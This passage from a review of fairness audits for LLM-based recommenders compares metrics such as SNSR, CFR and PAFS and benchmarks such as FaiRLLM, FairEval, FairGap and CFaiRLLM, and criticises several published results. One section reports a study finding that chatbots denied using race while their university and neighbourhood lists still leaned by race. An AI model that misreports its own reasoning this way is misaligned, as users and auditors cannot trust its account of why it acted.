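A permutation test on SNSR can't detect differences that SNSR itself misses, such as when two groups' lists each keep a different half of the neutral list. To detect those, an auditor has to compare the groups' lists directly, which requires at least two runs of each sensitive prompt. The auditor computes how much further apart a man's and a woman's lists are than two lists for the same gender, then shuffles the gender labels among each user's lists (four if each prompt is run twice) to see how large that difference would be by chance.

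Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2025), in *FACTER*, use a direct measure called the Counterfactual Fairness Ratio, or CFR, to test their method of revising prompts. Despite its name, CFR is an average distance:

$$\text{CFR} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert_2\right],$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of the recommendations for user $x$, and $x'$ is the same user with a different sensitive attribute. If the embeddings have length 1, CFR can range from 0 to 2. Because it takes each user's distance before averaging, opposite changes for different users can't cancel out.

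CFR doesn't show which group the change harms, and it has no natural zero when the model's output varies between runs. It may also combine several changes. When Miró López-Feliu and colleagues re-tested FACTER, one version of their CFR changed a user's gender, age and occupation at once, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. Wu and He also point out that the word "counterfactual" is misleading for this kind of test, since only the prompt changes.

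### Two measures called SNSR

Fayyazi and colleagues also report SNSR and cite FaiRLLM for it, but they expand the name as "Sub-Network Similarity Ratio" and give a formula for the difference between "group-specific weights" in a model's layers. This formula is unrelated to FaiRLLM's measure, and it doesn't fit FACTER, which is meant to work without access to a model's weights.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues found that FACTER's code computes something else again, which is the gap they used to compare open requests with ranking. With $h_a$ as the average embedding, or centroid, for group $a$, the formula is

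$$\text{SNSR}_{\text{FACTER}} = \max_{a,b}\,(1 - h_a \cdot h_b).$$

The code's SNSV is the mean of these distances over all pairs of groups. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues adopted the code's version to compare their results with the original ones. This version uses no neutral list, so an SNSR of 0.041 from FACTER and one of 0.166 from FaiRLLM measure different things, and the smaller number doesn't indicate a fairer model.

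The centroid version also has problems. FACTER's code defines a group as each combination of gender, age and occupation, and leaves out groups with fewer than 30 members. There are 294 possible combinations, but the MovieLens test set had only 750 entries, and only two groups were large enough. The reported SNSR was the distance between those two. No group in the Amazon data reached 30 members, so there was no SNSR to report.

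Centroids also mix the effect of a stated attribute with real differences in taste, because each group contains different users. When Miró López-Feliu and colleagues analysed age alone, the gap for open requests to Llama 3 was 0.143 on MovieLens, where users had reported their ages. It was only 0.028 on Amazon, where the researchers had assigned ages at random, so age was unrelated to what people had watched. The catalogues differ in other ways, but much of the MovieLens gap may reflect differences in the films that people of different ages had watched.

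The centroid SNSR and CFR can move in opposite directions because a group's centroid may stay still while the recommendations for individual users shift in different directions. With FACTER's revised prompts, SNSR for Llama 3 on MovieLens fell from 0.037 to 0.032, while CFR rose from 0.667 to 0.702. The fall in SNSR was well within the variation between random seeds, so the rise in CFR is the more credible change.

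### What to report besides the gap

An audit should give the average for every group, because SNSR can't be interpreted without knowing whether the similarities were near 0.9 or near zero. It should also report how similar repeated lists are, how much an irrelevant word changes them, and how far apart the groups' lists are from each other. For lists of ten films, an invented set of results might look like this:

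| Lists compared | Average number of shared films |
|---|---|
| Neutral, repeated | 8.2 |
| Neutral and "left-handed" | 7.9 |
| Neutral and "man" | 7.6 |
| Neutral and "woman" | 6.9 |
| "Man", repeated | 8.2 |
| "Woman", repeated | 8.1 |
| "Man" and "woman" | 6.1 |

The man's and woman's lists differ by only 0.7 of a film in their overlap with the neutral list. But they share about two fewer films with each other than repeated lists for the same gender do, so the gap understates the effect of gender. Adding "man" to the prompt changes the neutral list only slightly more than adding "left-handed" does. This is compatible with the model assuming a male user by default but doesn't prove it.

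The auditor should also report the numbers of prompts, groups and tests, and an uncertainty interval for each average and for the difference between the two groups. Anyone who still reports SNSR should include its formula, because the name now refers to more than one measure.

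## What the audits have found

Audits with paired prompts have repeatedly found that stating a sensitive attribute changes an LLM recommender's list, sometimes almost completely. There is much less evidence that the change leaves some groups with worse lists than others.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Zhang and colleagues ran FaiRLLM on ChatGPT in 2023, asking for 20 titles each time. Measured by PRAG*, the gaps between the groups closest to and furthest from the neutral list (SNSR) were:

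| Attribute | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.0705 | 0.1162 |
| Continent | 0.0352 | 0.1468 |
| Country | 0.0334 | 0.2145 |
| Occupation | 0.0295 | 0.0575 |
| Race | 0.0261 | 0.2191 |
| Age | 0.0186 | 0.0098 |
| Gender | 0.0116 | 0.0926 |
| Body type | 0.0069 | 0.0289 |

On PRAG*, religion had the largest gap for music and race the largest for films. Religion also had the largest music gap on Jaccard and SERP*, and race, country and continent had the three largest film gaps on all three measures. The ranking of the smallest gaps varied more between measures. Age had the smallest film gap on PRAG*, but on Jaccard its gap (0.029) was almost four times that of body type (0.0075).

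The smallest gaps may be due to chance. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, chance alone would produce gaps of about 0.007 between two groups and 0.011 among three. The gaps for body type in music recommendations and for age in film recommendations are no larger than that.

Even the large gaps look modest when converted from Jaccard scores into titles. For race, ChatGPT kept about 13 of the neutral list's 20 films for the closest group and about 10 for the furthest. The largest gap in music was for religion, where it kept about 16.5 of 20 songs for the closest group and 15.8 for the furthest, a difference of less than one song. Every religion lost three or four songs, so mentioning a religion at all mattered more than which one.

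Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the gaps persist when the test changes. They shortened the lists and, for continent only, tried misspellings and Chinese prompts. Fans described as "Afrian" or "Africcan" got lists that were relatively far from the neutral list, as "African" fans did. In Chinese, the lists for African and Asian fans again matched the neutral list less well than the lists for American fans did. The order of the continents therefore doesn't depend on one spelling or one language, but all these checks used the same model.

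### GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash

In FairEval, Sah and colleagues added two newer models to the comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table compares the gaps in Jaccard similarity, the measure on which their published figures are most consistent.

| Attribute | ChatGPT, music | GPT-4o, music | Gemini, music | ChatGPT, films | GPT-4o, films | Gemini, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.055 | 0.190 | 0.348 | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.260 |
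| Continent | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.136 | 0.139 | 0.088 | 0.151 |
| Country | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.103 | 0.193 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| Occupation | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.103 | 0.052 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| Race | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| Age | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Gender | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Body type | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.041 |

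The clearest result is for religion in music recommendations. In all three models, specifying any religion moved the list further from the neutral list than specifying any value of any other attribute. Gemini kept about 15 of the neutral list's 25 songs for one religion and about 3 for another. The published table doesn't identify the religions or show the songs. Gemini may have switched to religious music for one group, which some listeners would welcome and others would find absurd.

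The film results for race are harder to interpret. The gap shrinks from 0.166 in ChatGPT to 0.118 in GPT-4o and 0.071 in Gemini, but Gemini's smaller gap partly reflects lists that changed a lot for every race. Gemini kept between 45% and 53% of the neutral list, depending on the race, while ChatGPT kept between 49% and 66%.

The rest of FairEval's figures need caution. Besides the Gemini film rows that duplicate ChatGPT's music results, GPT-4o's music results for race and country have the same highest and lowest averages on SERP* and PRAG*, but different ones on Jaccard. The race figures are probably the wrong ones, because their SNSV on PRAG* is more than half their SNSR, which is mathematically impossible.

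Gemini's PRAG* gap for body type in music, 0.0966, looks like a typing error. With only two body types, the SNSV should be half the gap, but it is 0.0078. The two figures would agree if the lowest average were 0.6907 instead of the printed 0.6097, which would reduce the gap to 0.0156.

Sah and colleagues republished the Gemini figures in their 2026 paper on uncertainty. The paper's headline SNSR of 0.1363 is the gap between continents for music, measured by Jaccard similarity, but the highest and lowest averages printed in FairEval, 0.5564 and 0.4291, differ by 0.1273. Gemini's gap for religion is more than twice as large as its gap for continent.

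The two papers also report different results for misspelt and French prompts. In FairEval, GPT-4o stayed above 0.7214 on PRAG* while Gemini fell as low as 0.5892. The later paper attributes both numbers to Gemini. Whichever is right, a score of 0.5892 is weak evidence that the altered prompts made Gemini less stable, because its average for one continent in music was already 0.546 with correctly spelt English prompts.

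Sah and colleagues use predictive entropy as their measure of uncertainty. It is high when a model spreads its probability over many different answers. The evidence in their main text comes from earlier studies. In one, Kweon and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt greatly changed the lists from fine-tuned Llama and GPT models, and that rankings tended to be less accurate when entropy was higher. This sensitivity to the prompt is a good reason to add wording controls to an audit. But an auditor would have to compare entropy between demographic groups to connect uncertainty with fairness, and Sah and colleagues' main text doesn't include that comparison.

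### Personality

FairEval also includes prompts that describe the user's personality. Sah and colleagues summarise the results with a Personality-Aware Fairness Score:

$$\text{PAFS} = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|s(p)-\bar{s}\right|$$

Here $P$ is the set of personality prompts, $s(p)$ is the similarity between the list for prompt $p$ and the neutral list, and $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity. A score of 1 means that the lists for all personalities were equally similar to the neutral list. GPT-4o scored between 0.976 and 0.997, and Gemini between 0.944 and 0.991.

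These near-perfect scores come from a scale on which it is hard to score badly. PAFS can't fall below 0.5, because similarities between 0 and 1 can't differ from their mean by more than 0.5 on average. Applied to races, the formula would give a score of at least 0.94 for FaiRLLM's race gap for films, one of the largest gaps in that audit. A model that replaced the whole list for every personality would score 1, a weakness PAFS shares with SNSR.

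Sah studied personality again in PerFairX, using ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and concluded that fitting recommendations to a user's personality tends to increase demographic disparity. Sah measured disparity as the difference between two groups in the probability of receiving a recommendation. For films, this difference rose from 0.679 to 0.825 with ChatGPT and from 0.237 to 0.726 with DeepSeek.

This experiment can't support the conclusion. It used five user profiles for films and five for music, so no demographic group in either domain had more than four people. The example of a personality prompt also requests a different kind of film from the neutral prompt. It describes an introvert who "prefers thoughtful, emotional stories", while the neutral prompt requests popular films for a general audience.

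The neutral results are more puzzling because a request on behalf of a general audience contains nothing about the user, so the model can't have treated men and women differently when answering it. The disparity of 0.679 must come from run-to-run variation or from the way Sah calculated the score. Sah also describes ChatGPT as slightly fairer to demographic groups, but in the table DeepSeek has the lower disparity for both films and music.

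### New users and unstated attributes

Recommender researchers call a user's lack of history a cold start. Ma and colleagues list a 2025 audit of cold-start bias by Andre and colleagues among the extensions of FaiRLLM. They class it with studies of linguistic and knowledge bias, meaning associations a model learns in pretraining, such as those between a place or profession and certain tastes. A stated attribute may be almost all the information a model has about a new user, so it could easily have more influence than it would alongside twenty rated films.

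Ma and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues (2024) for the finding that implicit cues can lead to unfairness even when a request contains no explicit sensitive attribute. The gap that Rotar and colleagues produced in news recommendations using only pronouns is consistent with this. Removing the word "female" from a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

### Six open-weight models

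FairGap, from 2026, is the broadest of these audits. Lu and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on films, books and games. Their output shift runs from 0, when the lists for two groups are identical, to 1, when they have no title in common. Averaged over the six models, the shifts were:

| Attribute changed | Films | Books | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.453 | 0.684 | 0.676 |
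| Age | 0.631 | 0.817 | 0.582 |
| Race | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.406 |

In 48 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and attribute, the shift was at least 0.40. The largest was 0.983, for Mistral-7B's film lists when the user's race changed. At that level, the two lists have almost nothing in common. For comparison, dropping the top film from a list of ten, moving the other nine up and adding a new film at the end would produce a shift of 0.36 under rescaled rank-biased overlap, which the code probably used.

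Lu and colleagues conclude that race consistently has the strongest effect in domains with rich text, such as films and books. The averages support this, but the results for individual models are less consistent. Race caused the largest shift in only 6 of the 12 model-domain pairs for films and books, and in none of the 6 for games. Across all 18 pairs, age caused the largest shift in 7, race in 6 and gender in 5. For games, Qwen-7B's lists hardly changed with race (0.074) but changed considerably with age (0.514).

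FairGap used greedy decoding, which should keep run-to-run variation low, but it had no control prompts with an irrelevant word added. Some of the shifts may therefore reflect sensitivity to wording. The differences between the four age pairs also suggest this. The largest shifts for race are harder to explain this way.

The benchmark also includes Match@10, a rough measure of quality that scores how well the recommended items fit the genres in the user's history. Changing the attribute altered this score by 0.03 to 0.31 on average. Many of these differences are large, since the average scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. But they are absolute differences, so they don't show whether, for example, women or men got the better match.

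### Accuracy for real users

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict FairGap. They gave four open models, all released between July and November 2024, the histories of real users. One prompt contained only the history, and the other added three of the user's real attributes:

- For films, the attributes were gender, age and occupation.
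- For music, they were gender, age and country.
- For jobs, they were degree, field of study and years of experience.

They then checked each list of ten against what the user went on to watch, listen to or apply for. Their main measure, NDCG, gives more credit for correct items nearer the top of the list, and a perfect list scores 1.

| Model | Films, without → with attributes | Music, without → with | Jobs, without → with |
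|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.231 → 0.215 | 0.462 → 0.463 | 0.041 → 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 → 0.148 | 0.406 → 0.415 | 0.024 → 0.012 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.200 → 0.208 | 0.310 → 0.208 | 0.050 → 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.207 → 0.221 | 0.241 → 0.198 | 0.050 → 0.048 |

Rampisela and colleagues conclude that adding the attributes has little effect on accuracy or fairness, except for Ministral-8B in music. The film results fit this conclusion, since changes of 0.02 or less could easily be due to chance with 620 users. The music results fit it less well, because Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 18%, which is far too much to be due to chance with 16,611 users.

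For jobs, all four models did worse when the prompt included the user's education and experience, even though these are good reasons to recommend one job over another. But the numbers are tiny. GLM-4-9B found at least one correct job for about 28 of the 523 users when the prompt left out these attributes and for about 17 when it included them. Job titles such as "Account Executive - 40k - 70K per year" are hard for any model to reproduce, so this test could miss a real improvement or harm.

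Rampisela and colleagues measured fairness by comparing average accuracy between intersectional groups, such as working women aged 25 to 49. One of their measures is the Gini index, which is 0 when every group has the same accuracy and approaches 1 when only one group gets any accurate recommendations. For music, it rose from 0.285 to 0.358 for Ministral-8B and from 0.262 to 0.298 for Qwen2.5-7B, the two models whose accuracy fell. The standard deviation between groups barely changed for Ministral-8B and fell for Qwen2.5-7B. The Gini index still rose because it divides the differences between groups by average accuracy, which had fallen.

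The film groups range from 2 to 279 people, and the smallest ones make the fairness scores unstable. In an appendix to the thesis, Rampisela repeats the comparison using precision, the fraction of recommended items that were correct, instead of NDCG. Adding the attributes made GLM-4-9B and Ministral-8B look less fair for films with NDCG but slightly fairer with precision. Because the changes reverse with the accuracy measure, they are poor evidence of an effect in either direction.

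### Different lists, similar accuracy

The findings of these two audits are mostly compatible, because FairGap's main score measures whether the items changed, while *Stairway to Fairness* measures whether the lists got better or worse. Both audits tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on film histories from MovieLens. In FairGap, changing the user's age shifted the two models' film lists by 0.620 and 0.805. In *Stairway to Fairness*, adding the user's real gender, age and occupation changed the models' film accuracy by 0.008 and 0.014.

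Both results can be true because most recommendations are misses. Suppose a user goes on to watch *Fargo*, and two lists each put *Fargo* first, followed by nine films the user never watches. If those nine films are different on each list, the lists share one of 19 titles, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.05, yet their accuracy is identical. This is close to what happened in practice. Even GLM-4-9B, the most accurate film recommender of the four, listed no correct film for 62% of users.

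Average accuracy can also hide unequal effects, because gains for some users can cancel losses for others. FairGap apparently calculates differences in genre match user by user, since the table gives a standard deviation for each difference, so gains and losses can't cancel in that measure.

The prompts also differ in whether the user attributes they state are true. Rampisela and colleagues gave the models each user's true attributes, which may add little to what the user's history already suggests. Lu and colleagues described every user once as a woman and once as a man, so for most users one description was false. A model might change its list more when the label doesn't fit the history. Sending both true and false attributes for the same real users would test this.

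The two audits measure different things. Accuracy can stay stable even when men and women are shown different films, and their lists can differ widely without either group being worse off. CFaiRLLM, the audit by Deldjoo and Di Noia, tries to connect the two measures by checking changed lists against users' preferences.

### What recurs and what varies

The effect of religion on music recommendations is the most consistent finding, but it comes from three models that were given nearly the same prompts. FaiRLLM and FairEval both found it, so it isn't peculiar to one model. The prompt template could still be the cause, for example through the slightly unnatural phrase "a Buddhist fan of" a pop singer.

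The evidence on race comes from more varied designs. Race has a large effect on film recommendations in FaiRLLM and on film and book recommendations in FairGap, and a smaller effect on music and games. Lu and colleagues suggest that their results differ by domain because the text about some domains is richer. Another possibility is that models associate many films and books, but fewer games, with the race of their characters or authors. These audits do not seem to have tested either explanation.

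The measured effect of age seems to depend partly on what is compared. In FaiRLLM, age had one of the smallest gaps for films, but in FairGap, which compared two ages directly, it changed film lists more than gender did. The two audits also used different models and prompts, so the comparison may not be the only reason their results differ.

Results also depend heavily on the model. When race changed, the shift in film lists ranged from 0.412 for Qwen-32B to 0.983 for Mistral-7B. Model size doesn't predict stability in any simple way. Qwen-32B's film lists were more stable than the smaller Qwen-7B's for all three attributes, but its game lists were less stable for all three. Ma and colleagues add that many studies report only a single run and that results depend strongly on prompts and decoding settings, so averaging the published gaps would be a mistake.

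None of these audits tested a model released in 2026. FaiRLLM tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT, FairEval tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and FairGap's largest model has 34 billion parameters. Today's assistants run newer, more capable models, and the older results are a poor guide to the size of their gaps. Between ChatGPT and GPT-4o, the film gap for race fell by more than a quarter, while the music gap for religion more than tripled. Part of these changes may come from FairEval's longer lists and different names.

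## Telling stereotyping from personalisation

The main objection to paired-prompt audits is that list similarity doesn't measure how well a list suits the user. Mentioning her group in the prompt may change the list for the better, or may leave unchanged a list that already suited her group badly.

A student who asks for scholarships should get a different list after mentioning that she is a woman, because some scholarships accept only women. A model that ignored her gender would get a perfect similarity score and leave those scholarships out. But if she asks for films like *Heat* and the model adds *The Notebook* because she is a woman, it has probably replaced evidence about her taste with a guess about women in general.

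### The case for equal lists

Equal treatment is easiest to defend when the model already has better evidence of a user's taste than the sensitive attribute. Rotar and colleagues hold that people with comparable histories should get similar recommendations, whatever their sensitive attributes. For example, twenty ratings of crime films reveal much more about someone's taste than gender does, so gender should add little to them.

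Equal lists may be desirable even where groups differ on average. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) point to redlining, which denied members of racial minorities housing and services outside certain areas of American cities. A chatbot that steers Black users to Black neighbourhoods could help keep a city segregated, even if many of those users like the suggestions.

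Requiring equal lists as a general rule, though, has absurd consequences. *HALF* treats a list as fairer the more closely it matches the neutral one, and describes OpenAI's o4-mini as particularly sensitive when the user is a minor. Similarity to the neutral list was 0.224 for minors with recent histories and 0.245 with top-rated ones, against averages of 0.231 and 0.248 for all groups, so minors' lists differed only slightly more than average. A larger difference might have been desirable, because a film recommender shouldn't give a child the same list as an adult.

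### The case for different lists

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research wrongly treats almost any difference between groups as bias. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group membership. As one example of the harm this can do, they cite Google's Gemini recommending Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

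Their own benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Wang and colleagues compute two scores:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

Here $A$ counts correct distinctions, and $B + C$ counts wrong answers to the same questions. $D + E$ counts the distinctions a model makes where it should treat the groups alike. A model that never distinguishes scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that makes every correct distinction, but also distinguishes wherever it shouldn't, scores 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

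GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Prompting models to avoid bias usually lowered their DiffAware scores. In some cases, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to saying that neither sex was.

Models may be better at recognising relevant differences than their scores suggest. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to decide first whether a question warranted different treatment and then to answer it. This gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers suggest that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule, even when they can recognise relevant differences. However, giving models the correct decision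 for the first step did not always improve the final answer.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well a model would decide when to use an attribute in a recommendation. They do expose a gap in the usual audit, which doesn't establish whether the user wants the attribute used. Wang and colleagues distinguish questions about facts, questions about values, and prompts that leave it open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. "I am a female fan of Steven Spielberg" is of the third kind, because it leaves unclear whether the user wants her gender taken into account. A changed list is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not enough to conclude that the recommender is unfair.

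### Recommending places by race

Kantharuban and colleagues tested whether chatbots use race only when a user seems to want it. They sent about 120,000 requests for universities or neighbourhoods to seven chatbots. Some requests stated the user's race, for instance by adding "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, through dialect or a mention of something the models associated with a racial group. For each list of recommendations, the researchers used official statistics to compute the average share of students or residents who were of the user's race.

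Stating race openly raised this share considerably for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Those users might have wanted this, since "keep in mind" suggests that the model should use the information. But mentioning interests and organisations associated with these groups moved the lists in the same direction. A basketball fan who isn't Black and hasn't mentioned race could therefore receive recommendations meant for Black users. Dialect had a minimal effect that was only occasionally significant.

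After each list, the chatbot received the question of whether race had influenced its recommendations. The table gives GPT-4o's results for universities, as the average percentage of students of the user's race:

| User | Model answered yes | Model answered no | No identity in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | – | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| Black | 28.3 | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| Hispanic | 35.2 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
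| Asian | 9.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that models hide the influence of race, because even the lists in the "no" column lean towards the user's race. The lean here is less than two percentage points, and most of the large shifts are in the "yes" column, but some other models leaned more. When Llama 3.1 405B denied using race, the neighbourhoods it recommended to Hispanic users were 34.3% Hispanic, compared with 26.1% when the request contained no identity. The conclusion doesn't hold in every case. The universities GPT-4o Mini recommended to Black users averaged 11.18% Black when it denied using race, and 11.17% without an identity in the request.

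The lists hardly changed when White users revealed their race. Kantharuban and colleagues infer that the default suits White users and that others have to disclose more to get an equally personal answer. The second half of the objection is that deleting race from every request would make the lists equal but leave everyone with a default that fits one group best. The comparison is slightly uneven, because a share that starts at 78% has less room to rise than one that starts at 9%.

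Even users who want their race considered may get stereotyped recommendations. The neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black scored 0.11 on a diversity scale from 0 to 1, while the actual distribution of Black residents scored 0.77. Those neighbourhoods contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities in the test. When describing universities, the chatbots also emphasised "agricultural" programmes to Black students and "stem-focused" ones to Asian students. The word "agricultural" may come from university names rather than a stereotype, since several historically Black universities have it in theirs.

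A list with a high share of items associated with the user's race is not necessarily a good recommendation. A Black student may want a historically Black university, or may care only about the engineering department and the fees. To find out whether the changed list is better, an auditor needs evidence of what the user likes.

### Keeping only the hits

Deldjoo and Di Noia designed CFaiRLLM to supply that evidence. Their approach, which they call true preference alignment, uses each person's later behaviour to judge the recommendations:

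1. Split each user's history by date. The earlier part supplies the films for the prompt, and the later part, an average of 27 ratings per MovieLens user, is held out.
2. Ask the model for a neutral list and a sensitive list of ten items each.
3. Delete every item that the user's held-out data doesn't show they liked. The remaining items are the hits.
4. Compute the similarity of the two filtered lists, average it for each group, and take the gap between groups as before.

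If $N'$ and $S'$ are the hits on the neutral and sensitive lists, the filtered Jaccard similarity is

$$J' = \frac{|N' \cap S'|}{|N' \cup S'|}.$$

This ignores changes among films the user never went on to watch, which is a real improvement. But it measures whether the hits are the same films, and what matters more to the user is how many there are. In the following cases, each letter is a film the user liked:

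| Neutral hits | Sensitive hits | Filtered similarity | Change in hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | C, D | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | A, B, C, D | 0.5 | +2 |
| A, B, C, D | A, B | 0.5 | −2 |

In the second case, both lists contain two films the user liked, yet the filtered similarity is the lowest possible. The last two cases have the same score, although the user gains two good recommendations in one and loses two in the other.

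In their own example, Deldjoo and Di Noia judge fairness by counting hits, the recommended films that the user liked. A neutral list and a list for a woman each contain two hits, so they call the result fair, even though apparently only *Blade Runner* is on both lists. Their formula would give these lists a score of 1/3. In another example, the list for a teenage girl resembles the neutral list but has lost both hits, and they rightly call that unfair.

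### Does filtering show less unfairness?

Deldjoo and Di Noia tried this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, with users from MovieLens and LastFM. They conclude that true preference alignment gives fairer results than comparing whole lists, with gaps "consistently 3 to 10 times lower" in every scenario. But both scores measure the same recommendations, so changing the score can't make the recommendations fairer.

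The smaller gaps also have a simpler explanation. Few recommended films were hits, so filtering reduced every group's score to nearly zero and left little room for a gap. Dividing each gap by the average score of its groups allows for this. For MovieLens, using Jaccard similarity, the results are:

| Attribute and history | Gap, all films | Gap, hits only | Relative gap, all films | Relative gap, hits only |
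|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, random | 0.0010 | 0.0210 | 1% | 101% |
| Sex, top-rated | 0.0635 | 0.0152 | 10% | 25% |
| Sex, recent | 0.0424 | 0.0086 | 7% | 21% |
| Age, random | 0.0426 | 0.0045 | 26% | 22% |
| Age, top-rated | 0.0793 | 0.0437 | 13% | 63% |
| Age, recent | 0.0639 | 0.0296 | 10% | 61% |
| Both, random | 0.1082 | 0.0342 | 70% | 150% |
| Both, top-rated | 0.1288 | 0.0938 | 24% | 144% |
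| Both, recent | 0.1442 | 0.0666 | 27% | 171% |

The claim that gaps were 3 to 10 times lower holds for only four of the nine rows. In the first row, filtering made the gap 21 times larger. Deldjoo and Di Noia quote both numbers from that row and acknowledge that a higher value normally means more unfairness, but argue that the overall context still favours true preference alignment. Relative to the average score, the gap grew in eight of the nine rows.

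The filtered scores depend on very few films, so they are not good evidence that filtering reveals more unfairness. Fractions in the paper's appendix fit a sample of 109 men and 41 women, including seven women in the teenage group and eight in the oldest. With top-rated histories, the filtered scores of those eight women averaged 0.0125 and added up to 0.1.

That total is hard to explain with the printed formula. One woman would need ten different hits across her two lists, with only one of them on both, and none of the other seven women could have a hit on both of her lists. More likely, one woman had a single hit that appeared on both lists, and the code divided that count of one by the ten films on a list.

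If the code worked this way throughout, the gap of 0.0210 between men and women comes from about 34 shared hits among 109 men and four among 41 women. Users with more held-out films have more chances of a hit, so the gap may have little to do with how the model responded to the users' sex.

Deldjoo and Di Noia also found that combining sex and age produced the largest gaps, and suggested that a description like "young adult female" encourages a model to rely on stereotypes. This may be true, but the largest filtered gap, 0.0938, is between the seven teenage girls and the eight oldest women, and corresponds to about seven shared hits in one group and one in the other. With groups this small, the gap may be due to chance.

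The comparison of models has a similar problem. GPT-3.5 had smaller gaps than GPT-4o mini when whole lists were compared, but larger gaps when only hits were counted. Deldjoo and Di Noia take this to mean that GPT-4o mini changes its lists more but matches users' tastes better. A smaller gap in hits can't show that it matches tastes better, because a model with no hits would have no gap. They would need to compare how many hits each model gets.

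### Counting gains and losses

Deldjoo and Nazary (2024), in *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness*, make that direct comparison. They measure the benefit $B$ of a list by its hits or by how well it ranks them, and subtract the neutral list's benefit from the sensitive list's:

$$\Delta B = B(\text{sensitive}) - B(\text{neutral})$$

If stating an attribute increases the benefit to the user, that suggests useful personalisation, and a decrease suggests that the attribute made the list worse. The difference between two groups' changes shows which group gains more from disclosure. In the paper's example, stating gender changes the benefit by +0.12 for men and −0.15 for women, so the difference is 0.27 in men's favour. Keeping the sign avoids the main weakness of CFaiRLLM's filtered similarity, which can't distinguish a gain from a loss.

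The difference alone can still mislead. In these invented cases, the numbers are average hits before and after users state their gender:

| Case | Men | Women | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men gain, women lose | 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 2 |
| Everyone loses | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 0 |
| Women's lists are worse throughout | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 0 |

In the third case, the list stays unchanged but serves one group badly. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the quality of men's and women's neutral lists. Deldjoo and Nazary include such a comparison, called intrinsic fairness, in their framework but leave its results to later work.

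They tried the method on 80 MovieLens users, giving the model zero, one or two worked examples in the prompt. None of the six differences between men and women was statistically significant. With random histories and no worked examples, for instance, the benefit fell by 0.007 for men and 0.019 for women ($p = 0.73$). They also set every user's age group to a chosen value, regardless of real age. One of the six resulting differences between age groups was significant, at 0.055 ($p = 0.022$).

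That result is weak evidence of age bias. If no attribute had any effect and the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value that low. The reported averages also fit groups of 7 and 73 people, so the comparison includes very few users from one age group. The direction of the difference is also unclear, because Deldjoo and Nazary write that the system favoured older users, but by their own definitions the table shows no change for the young group and a loss for the old one.

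An auditor would need many more users to detect small differences, because hits are rare. Suppose each person's change in hits has a standard deviation of 1. The auditor would need about 1,600 users in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 hits at the usual 5% significance level.

### Better on average, worse for some

A recommender can stereotype users and still give them more hits on average. Suppose adding gender to the prompts moves the lists of ten women towards films that women typically watch. Seven of them have typical tastes and gain one hit each. The other three lose two hits each. The average rises by 0.1 hits per user, although the model has treated all ten women as if they had the same tastes.

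*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports this pattern in a study of how well personalised answers fit people's values. In five of seven models, a demographic profile raised average accuracy by up to 0.27, but only by making answers for members of the same group more alike. Users' real conversation histories partly offset the stereotyping and helped most where it was most severe. The study didn't test film or job lists, but it supports Rotar and colleagues' view that a person's own history is better evidence than their group.

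Group averages also hide differences between individuals in recommendation. In Rampisela and colleagues' audit of recommendation accuracy for real users, no measure of individual fairness consistently ranked the models in the same order as any measure of group fairness. An auditor should therefore report how many people in each group gained hits and how many lost them, as well as the average change.

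Another way to look for stereotyping is to test whether a list shifts towards items typical of the user's group. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) adds one factual sentence about the user's identity to an otherwise unchanged prompt, then checks for this shift using a table of how popular each item is within the group.

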